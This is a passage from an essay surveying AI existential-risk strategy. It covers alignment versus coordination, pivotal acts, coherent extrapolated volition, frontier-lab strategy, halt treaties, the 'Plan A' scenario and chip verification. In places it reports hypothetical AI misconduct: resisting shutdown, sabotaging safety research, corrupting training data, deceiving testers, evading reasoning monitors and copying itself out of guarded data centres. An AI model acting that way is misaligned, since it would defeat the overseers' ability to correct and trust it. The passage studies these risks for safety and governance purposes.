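Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with Critch that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any story about existential risk. But he argued that in each story people face a problem other than cooperation itself, which they would like to cooperate to solve, and that better cooperation competes with other ways of solving it, including working on it directly. In the production web, that problem is alignment. The automated companies' systems don't do what their owners want, and the owners end up with no profits and then die. Christiano thought the story would basically not happen if each system served its owner well.

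Critch imagined an automated chief executive that keeps its board content from one decision to the next, given what competitors are doing. He considered such a system highly but imperfectly aligned. Christiano saw a standard case of misalignment in a system that pleases its owners while drifting ever further from what they want. Part of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "alignment". If it means reliably pursuing what the designers intend, whether a system is aligned depends on how much they intended. In Critch's story, software would be aligned if it was built only to raise production, but not if it was built to make its owners rich and keep them safe.

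Critch and Christiano disagreed less than their essays suggested. Critch replied that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment specifically, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. But he expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, even though it might still be much less reliable than humanity needs to survive. Christiano considered this a reason to work on alignment, since better methods would let companies sacrifice less performance for safety.

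They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep looking after people. Christiano thought it cost so little that owners who did it would lose ground to competitors very slowly. Suppose one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, the generous owner's share of it has fallen by only about a third. Christiano's own rough figure was a half. Critch feared that small advantages would add up. A business culture indifferent to human values might make one country slightly more productive. Its rivals would then copy that culture, and no single step would alarm their leaders enough to bring them together.

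A similar argument arose over *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the convincing versions of that paper's argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. Human owners would still receive the income from capital, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who run the leading countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost theirs. The response estimates that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That estimate is a guess made after a couple of days' reading, and extreme concentration of power would still be a disaster for nearly everyone.

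One of the paper's co-authors stated its claim more cautiously in a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the co-author said, those representatives might fail to solve important collective problems. The co-author was unsure, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Several small states in an arms race might send AI diplomats who quickly negotiate a peace. Or the diplomats might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw, while states with weaker diplomats refused a complicated treaty for fear of eventually losing their power. Nobody has yet been able to observe such negotiations, so Christiano's confidence that alignment would solve these problems is hard to check.

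### If either would do, or only both

Roko Mijic argued in a 2023 post that humanity needs both to solve alignment and to reach a stable arrangement in which people remain the main beneficiaries of civilisation. A commenter, Max H, thought that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice. Max H reasoned that a competent world government could prevent anyone from building AGI for as long as it liked, and that with a complete technical solution, the researchers in control would probably aim their AI at something good for everyone. Mijic answered that the researchers might have as little say as physicists had over the hydrogen bomb, and that even controllable superintelligences would displace people as an invasive species does. Another commenter thought it quite a gamble to trust whoever was in charge to turn down nearly unlimited power.

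An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that alignment has a 30 per cent chance of success and that adequate coordination has an independent chance of 10 per cent. If either is enough, humanity is lost only when both fail, so the chance of survival is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 per cent. If survival requires both, it is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. Improving one chance by ten points then has these effects:

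| | Survival if either suffices | Survival if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 37% | 3% |
| **Coordination rises to 20%** | 44% | 6% |
| **Alignment rises to 40%** | 46% | 4% |

If success in either alignment or coordination suffices, raising the chance of success in alignment by ten points adds nine points to the chance of survival, and the same increase for coordination adds seven. If both are necessary, the increase for coordination adds three points and the increase for alignment only one. Pessimism about coordination therefore supports opposite conclusions in the two cases. If Max H is right, it is a reason to concentrate on alignment, which has the better prospects. If Mijic is right, it is a reason to concentrate on coordination, where each point gained adds three times as much to the chance of survival as a point gained in alignment.

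This still doesn't make coordination the main cause of the danger, even when both problems must be solved. Of the 97 per cent of cases that end badly, alignment alone fails in 7, coordination alone fails in 27, and both fail in 63. In those 63, solving only one problem would not have prevented the bad outcome, so neither failure contributed more than the other, just as neither the length nor the width of a field contributes more to its area. We can still ask which problem is easier to make progress on. If the same effort would raise the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point but the chance of solving coordination by only a quarter of a point, it helps more when applied to alignment, because it adds 0.1 points to the chance of survival rather than 0.075.

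The comparison between the two columns also makes Max H's view look stronger than it should, because it uses the same chances of success in both. Alignment is enough alone only if it produces an AI that can hold off every later and more reckless developer, and if the people in control of that AI use it well, while coordination is enough alone only if it lasts until alignment is solved. Such complete successes are less likely than partial ones. If the chances were 10 per cent for alignment and 3 per cent for coordination, the chance of survival would be about 13 per cent rather than 37.

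Researchers may not be able to solve alignment once and for all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the problem changes with the environment in which AI systems work. Critch had similarly argued that a system that behaves as intended 99.99 per cent of the time sounds aligned, but that its chance of doing so a million times in a row is practically zero if each occasion is independent.

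The chances of adequate coordination and of solving alignment are not independent, since an agreement to slow down gives alignment researchers more time. Suppose that adequate coordination has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of solving alignment from 30 to 60 per cent. If survival requires both, its chance doubles from 3 to 6 per cent, and each further percentage point of coordination raises it by twice as much as before. If either is enough, the chance of survival doesn't change, because coordination would already have been sufficient.

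There is little evidence about which problem responds better to effort. Critch complained that almost everyone concerned with existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation, which suggests that some easy gains in cooperation may remain. Christiano favoured better coordination among existing people and institutions, but was sceptical of most of the technical research on cooperation that Critch recommended. When asked about stirring up public fear of AI, Yudkowsky thought it might produce a delay of three months or two years, and asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end. Whether a delay would be useful depends on how much progress researchers could make on alignment in two years.

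## The first path: build aligned AI before anyone builds a dangerous one

People who expect little from governments or from agreements between companies can still hope for a technical solution. A careful group would build powerful AI before anyone else, make sure it did what they intended, and use it to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. This would require a small number of able people to solve a very hard scientific problem, but it wouldn't require politicians to become wise or rivals to become trustworthy. Supporters of this path think solving the problem is more likely than a worldwide improvement in institutions within a few years.

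The plan works only if alignment can be solved in time, the careful group is ahead of everyone else, its lead is long enough to use, and it uses its power well. If each condition has a 60 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the plan has a 13 per cent chance of success. At 80 per cent each, it has a 41 per cent chance. Even 13 per cent could justify the attempt if every alternative were worse and a failed attempt did no extra harm, but many critics think a failed attempt would do a great deal of harm.

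### A pivotal act by a limited AI

A pivotal act is a single action, usually taken with powerful AI, that permanently stops others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models. He uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the AI would need. He doesn't recommend doing it, and he thinks tracking down every chip would be needlessly hard to do safely.

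He expects AGI to spread to less and less careful developers, so he thinks restraint by the leaders would only postpone the disaster. Building a harmless AI doesn't help either. He remarked that a sponge is harmless too, and it won't stop a reckless competitor.

A pivotal act is attractive because the AI needs to be safe for only one task. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained the simple methods that work. Without the textbook, they must succeed on their first attempt with a system that could kill everyone, using methods they have tried only on weaker systems. The AI must also let people correct it or switch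 it off, though almost any goal gives it a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

An obvious alternative is to use an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answers that if a weak AI could do what is needed, people could do it now. He argues that an AI that can do what people can't must find plans they would not have found, so they can't check all the consequences before it acts. This reasoning is open to doubt, because an AI might be useful simply by doing a lot of ordinary work. A hundred thousand copies of a competent programmer could repair much of the world's software in a month, without taking any step that a human programmer couldn't follow. Yudkowsky would have to show that no such work could stop a reckless developer, and his argument makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

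### How rivals would respond

Critch (2022), who also wrote the production web story, thinks merely intending a pivotal act is harmful. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes a hypothetical institution that plans to shut down its rivals by hacking them, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, turning the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threatening them. It would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its staff would begin to suspect any colleague who had doubts. Once it had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use the system quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

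Competitors would also find out about the plan to destroy their laboratories, since employees change jobs and talk. They would then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to hurry. In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, teams take greater risks the worse they think it would be for a rival to win, and these competitors would have strong reason to think it very bad.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one. But he denies that the first developer must therefore attack the others. Well before it has AGI, that developer will probably have lesser but still surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI. Critch even wants humanity to have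 ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI developers to prepare them.

One commenter answered with the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists have demonstrated its dangers and proposed many rules, but the world still hasn't banned it, even though everyone understands plagues and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. The commenter accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause trouble, but thought a single group was more likely to succeed than a coalition of governments "by multiple orders of magnitude". The commenter gave no calculation for this very large claim, and the gain-of-function example supports only the part about governments.

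Another commenter argued that once the chips melted, governments would regard the group as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories. To prevent that, the AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and the group would have to govern the world or control those who did. An AI that could do all this safely might be about as hard to build as one fit to run the world, in which case limiting it to one task would have gained little. The first commenter suggested that mass persuasion might avoid a war, or that long-lived machines could keep destroying new chips. The critic replied that mass persuasion would amount to taking over the world anyway, and that people would find a way around the machines. Nobody in the exchange identified a limited act that would be enough to stop others from building dangerous AI.

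Secrecy is another difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks a developer needs to work for a long time without publishing or demonstrating its progress, because if it becomes secretive only in the last months, rivals will already have nearly everything they need. He also expects any secret known to 150 employees to leak. Critch's alternative depends on demonstrations to outsiders, which could help rivals catch up, so a developer has to trade off outside support against the length of its lead.

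Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk. According to one reader's summary of the discussion, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would need measures the public does not now consider acceptable.

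### Coherent extrapolated volition

Whoever carried out a pivotal act would still have to decide what to do with their AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and act on it. CEV is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and it would extrapolate them in the way people would want it to.

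In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If Fred were the person he wants to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

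The AI would then have to combine billions of such volitions, weighing each by its strength and clarity. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant successors would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely, for instance by shutting itself down.

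CEV is meant to stop whoever builds the first superintelligence from imposing their own values, by giving the builders' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. But the builders would still choose the method of extrapolation, and other people would have to trust them to use it. They would find it hard to prove that the method worked, because some results might be incomprehensible to anyone alive. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow someone's true wishes while that person protested. He thought an AI needed different precautions, because a machine that carried out a fatal wish exactly as ordered would be little better than a murderer.

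People's improved wishes might also conflict. Two people who knew every fact about animal minds, and had argued for a century, might still disagree about whether to eat meat. An AI that acts only where people agree could leave such cases alone, but if it found too little agreement, it might not secure the world at all.

Yudkowsky later concluded that CEV is far too complicated for a first attempt. An AI that pursues humanity's volition without accepting human correction must have exactly the right goal from the start. He thought that building a limited AI that accepts correction was somewhat less hopeless, though still beyond what researchers are on course to achieve. CEV is therefore more plausible as a project for after a pivotal act has removed the time pressure than as a way to win a race.

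### A careful company at the frontier

People have tried this path by founding a safety-minded company and competing. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that to influence how AGI affects society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. To prevent a reckless race in the final stages, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this clause as a safeguard, together with a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit board that could overrule commercial interests.

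Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. On this view, a company that stayed far behind the frontier out of caution could do little of the most important research. Anthropic acknowledged that its work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it had used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before releasing a product.

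Anthropic also planned for different levels of difficulty in aligning AI. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, its safety work matters less. If alignment is hard but possible, it hopes to find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is essentially impossible, it means to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions can stop dangerous development. Its strategy would then depend on those institutions, although the first path was supposed to work without them.

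Yudkowsky had in mind using a lead to disable rivals, but neither company proposes this. Its lead therefore helps only if other developers copy its methods or governments listen to it. Some might, particularly if safe methods also make better products. But a developer that doesn't care for the methods can ignore them, and Yudkowsky's pivotal act was meant to stop that kind of developer.

A lead would be more useful if AI could do the alignment research. An AI that did research ten times as fast as a person could do five years of a person's work in a six-month lead, and a company could run thousands of copies. Anthropic argued in 2023 that making models more honest and easier to correct would let them assist with such research. The danger is that a misaligned AI would be helping to align its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the possibility that a model might quietly do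 worse than it could on safety research, sabotage particular projects, or corrupt the data used to train later models. People can guard against this where a result is easier to check than to produce, as with many mathematical proofs, but a claim that a much more intelligent system will remain loyal doesn't have that advantage.

A careful company that joins the race makes it more likely that a careful developer comes first, but it also makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time to solve alignment. Whether it should join depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world is safe if and only if a careful developer comes first and has solved alignment. Without the new company, a careful developer has a 20 per cent chance of coming first and a 40 per cent chance of having solved alignment if it does, so the chance of safety is 8 per cent. With the new company,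 the chance that a careful developer comes first rises to 50 per cent. If the chance of solving alignment in time falls to 30 per cent, the chance of safety rises to 15 per cent. If it falls to 10 per cent, the chance of safety is only 5 per cent, and the company should have stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and founders of AI companies have an interest in believing that their own entry does more good than harm.

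Anthropic argued in the 2026 report that its development so far "pass[es] a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The company distinguished the risk its own systems add from the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The distinction matters because ten companies could each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and each consider its share acceptable, even though together they would add almost ten.

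OpenAI's chief executive now writes, in *Our principles*, that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that power over AI should be widely shared (Altman, 2026). He expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further. He doesn't repeat the promise to stop and assist a rival. If he is right that no lab can succeed alone, leading the field is at most part of a solution.

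### Whether alignment work brings the danger closer

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that alignment research can make a catastrophe more likely even when it succeeds. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough for the general public. Its success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects the pattern to continue, because better alignment makes more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments, and therefore more profitable to build.

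Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not anyone lost control of it. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. An aligned system might refuse to help with one, but armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can build systems that don't refuse, or modify existing ones so that they don't. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that removing such restraints from one openly available model cost only a few hundred dollars. Unless a single organisation with an aligned superintelligence dominated everyone else, others would build superintelligences too, with conflicting aims.

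Yudkowsky's pivotal act is designed to prevent that, but it would give somebody overwhelming power. Nielsen's objection is therefore much stronger against a company that aligns its own models but does not restrain its competitors. Some readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He replied that a swimmer may need stronger arms to reach the Olympics, but will not get there by training only the arms. He would ask whether a given project makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society.

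Nielsen also considered a historical argument against his view. If somebody in 5000 BCE had learned that individuals would one day command a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have predicted ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen thinks it foolish to assume that governance will improve quickly enough this time. The earlier improvement took seven thousand years, which supports his view.

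His history of ChatGPT is harder to generalize from. If other researchers would soon have found another way to make chatbots presentable, Christiano's method sped up the race by only a few months. How much later alignment work speeds it up likewise depends on how soon companies would have managed without that work. Methods that make a product more pleasant probably speed up development more than methods that reveal hidden faults, because a company can sell a more pleasant product but may have to delay a release after finding a fault.

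### "A Climb to Armageddon"

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a stranger objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, which is that safety measures that work for a while may make an eventual disaster worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up would kill her.

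Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure will occur, meaning something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They don't extend the argument to sterile surgical instruments or door locks, which don't make the next accident much worse.

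One can deny that failure is certain, but safety would then have to be extraordinarily good. Suppose that without safety measures the first failure kills 10,000 people, and that with them it either kills ten million or never happens. The measures reduce expected deaths only if the chance of no failure is above 99.9 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such reliability is possible, because safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and switches, and because precision gets harder as it approaches perfection, while doing damage requires no precision. Using powerful AI for protection might not help, since it could be disastrous if its power to harm exceeded its power to protect even briefly.

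They also consider people who would use techniques that limit the damage of a failure, and people who object to looking only at the first failure. The second group has a good point. A fall from four feet ends the climb, but a disaster that killed 10,000 people might not stop AI development. If developers carried on and the larger disaster followed anyway, leaving out the safety measures would have saved nobody. The argument works only if an early failure stops the development of AI or teaches people how to prevent the next one. In a race, a developer may conclude from a rival's accident only that the rival was careless.

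Supporters of the first path can also answer that if an aligned AI permanently ended dangerous development, people would have to keep improving their safety measures and avoiding failure only until then. This argument supports a pivotal act more than it supports a company that expects to keep releasing stronger models indefinitely.

### What researchers can show in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. By February 2026 it could make a detailed case that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable, was fairly safe. In a risk report that dealt mainly with that model, Anthropic rated the risk that the model would sabotage important work as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon. For new types,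 it rated the risk as low, but "with substantial uncertainty".

The case about sabotage has four parts. Experience with earlier models, and the difficulty of deliberately making subtly misaligned ones for research, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests before release found some misalignment in particular contexts but no coherent dangerous goals. The model seemed unable to deceive its testers well enough to invalidate the tests. It also had limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out long software projects.

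The last two parts concern what the model could not do, so they weaken as models improve, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. The report itself says that if AI did major technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do, serious sabotage would become highly plausible, depending on the AI's goals and on how well people monitored it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before acting, partly to catch harmful plans. If that reasoning becomes less informative, they lose one of their better safeguards.

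Good test results are also weaker evidence about superintelligence than one might hope. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a world in which alignment is impossible might look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a researcher sees a one in three chance that alignment will fail for superintelligence. Suppose also that a present-day model would pass its tests 95 per cent of the time if alignment will succeed, and 80 per cent of the time if it will fail. When a model passes, the researcher's estimated chance of failure should drop only from 33 to about 30 per cent.

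Researchers can study the failures of advanced systems early by trying to provoke them in models too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if researchers foresee which failures to look for, manage to produce them, and find fixes that still work on a far more capable system. He expects many of the problems to appear for the first time only after AI can deceive the people testing it.

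## The second path: create institutions able to govern AI

People who doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time usually want governments to hold back AI development. No company or national government has the authority to do that worldwide, so the second path requires new institutions that can govern every developer able to build dangerous AI.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher described four scenarios. Governments might regulate lightly and leave companies to compete. The United States might run a national project to build superintelligence before its rivals. Countries might threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Or they might jointly build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and use it to halt development. Barnett and Scher thought only the halt kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably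 low. Under other proposals, which fall between these scenarios, countries would keep developing AI, but slowly, jointly or under each other's inspection.

### A halt until alignment is solved

A halt agreement is an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a set limit until it is safe to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.

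The treaty's main limits are on floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs when training a model. Countries would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Because further training can improve a finished model, countries would also ban any that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

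Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Countries would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also want the halt to begin before such a model exists. Until then, governments mainly have to prevent large training runs, which take thousands of specialised chips. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to control everyone who could run a copy.

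The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would keep the list of approved techniques. Most other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect reluctant countries to respond to offers of security and access to AI, or to sanctions.

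Members would presume that anyone who broke the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. They would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment researchers have had several years of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can be confident that it would be enough. They also say that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures that burden governments less.

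### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a design with a faster timetable, in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. (Ryan Greenblatt's plans A to E are a separate scheme.) *AI 2040* is a story in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

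Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI systems convinces the American government that it is losing control. It can't slow its own companies without letting China catch up, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees because it has similar fears and, being behind, prefers an enforced tie to losing.

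The two countries put almost all their AI chips in data centres open to each other's auditors. Private companies still train models there, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people and spend years using these AIs to solve alignment. To avoid relying on the AIs' loyalty, they keep them in guarded data centres whose outside connections are too slow for a model to copy itself out, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

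If alignment succeeds, the governments would hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to aligned AIs in about 2040. The AIs would, for example, have the final say over launching nuclear weapons, while people would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence would come after that. Other countries would share the benefits and follow the rules, but would have little say in making them.

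A country that breaks the deal risks losing its data centres. Each side can destroy the other's, but must expect to lose its own in return. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Both designs would slow AI down, but they guard against different failures. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that people will resume development before they have solved alignment. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse first, as arms-control agreements often have. During a long slowdown, computing also gets cheaper, hidden projects advance, and the cumulative danger of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic grows.

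The AI Futures Project's team estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by 2040. If the deal began in 2029 and its risk of failure were constant, that risk would be about 6 per cent a year. A halt that failed at the same rate would have about a one in five chance of lasting 25 years. A halt might be sturdier than Plan A, because members would not have to keep agreeing on how far to raise the ceiling, but its supporters would need some reason of that kind to expect it to last for decades.

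### How each side would check the other

Neither country would trust the other's promises, so both designs depend on verification, which typically works by detecting violations (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI needs a lot of it and governments can track the hardware or change its design.

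Inspectors would first find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. To find the rest, inspectors would follow the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers, require owners to report what they have, look for unexplained electricity use, and visit suspicious sites at short notice. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding some of its chips.

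They would also watch the factories. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few plants can make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each plant and make sure they went to licensed sites. Without this check, an accurate list of existing chips would soon be out of date.

Auditors would then have to find out whether the chips were training a new model or using an existing one, which is the hardest part technically. In ordinary training, racks of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. Auditors could remove the fast network between racks and limit each rack to 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for answering users' questions. At that speed, sending one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter, and training normally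 needs a great many sets. Some training methods exchange corrections much less often, so the limit would slow cheating but might not stop it.

Auditors could also record what goes into and out of each rack, and repeat a random sample of the work on a separate computer. If an operator says its data centre only answered questions, the same model given the same questions should produce the same answers. An auditor who repeats 1 per cent of the jobs has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false report if there are 300. The difficulty is keeping the separate computer from leaking trade secrets or users' private conversations.

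Finally, inspectors would interview researchers, and governments could reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. This is the main check on banned research, which may leave no physical trace. It works less well where informing on a secret state project means prison, and would work less well everywhere if AI systems did the research and fewer people knew about it.

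Much of this technology has yet to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years by installing special-purpose hardware and setting up a data centre that both sides trust. Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people planned the work, and says efforts to build the field are only beginning. A crisis could therefore make governments willing to sign an agreement before they are able to verify compliance.

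### What China could train on 1.5 per cent of its chips

Alexander cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up roughly a third of China's stock at the end of 2025. The whole stock was therefore equivalent to about two million H100s, and the 1.5 per cent not found would be equivalent to about 30,000.

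An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, but training never uses all of that speed. A well-run data centre might reach 40 per cent, while chips scattered among several secret sites might reach only 10 or 20. The last column of the table assumes that better methods have made each operation nine times as useful.

| Share of peak speed used | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in one year | Equivalent with the better methods |
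|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 4 days | 9 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| **20%** | 2 days | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| **40%** | 1 day | 3.7 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^27 |

Hidden chips could therefore pass the halt agreement's limit within days, and even at the slowest speed they could do more than 20 times as much computing in a year as DeepSeek-R1 required. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate leaves about 0.1 per cent of chips unmonitored. In China that would be 2,000 chips, which could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed. Searches would work by keeping secret projects small and slow, because no plausible search would make the limit physically impossible to break.

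The percentage understates how hard the search would be, because some of the chips were smuggled. Even if inspectors found every legally acquired chip, they would have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to leave only 30,000 missing. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million were smuggled, so inspectors might not know when to stop looking. But 30,000 H100s, with their cooling and other equipment, would need roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town, which could help inspectors find them. Smuggled chips in ordinary commercial data centres may also not be hard to find once the Chinese government cooperates.

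The same percentage will mean more chips later. In one branch of the Plan A story, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations a year. The Plan A team still gave such a project only about a 10 per cent chance of secretly reaching the level of top human experts before 2040, partly because it would have about a thirtieth of the computing that leading laboratories had before the deal. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

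During a halt, even a slow hidden project would eventually take the lead, because everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, legal developers continue working with far more chips and may stay ahead, but a secret superintelligence would emerge into a world with many robots and data centres it could use.

### A joint multinational project

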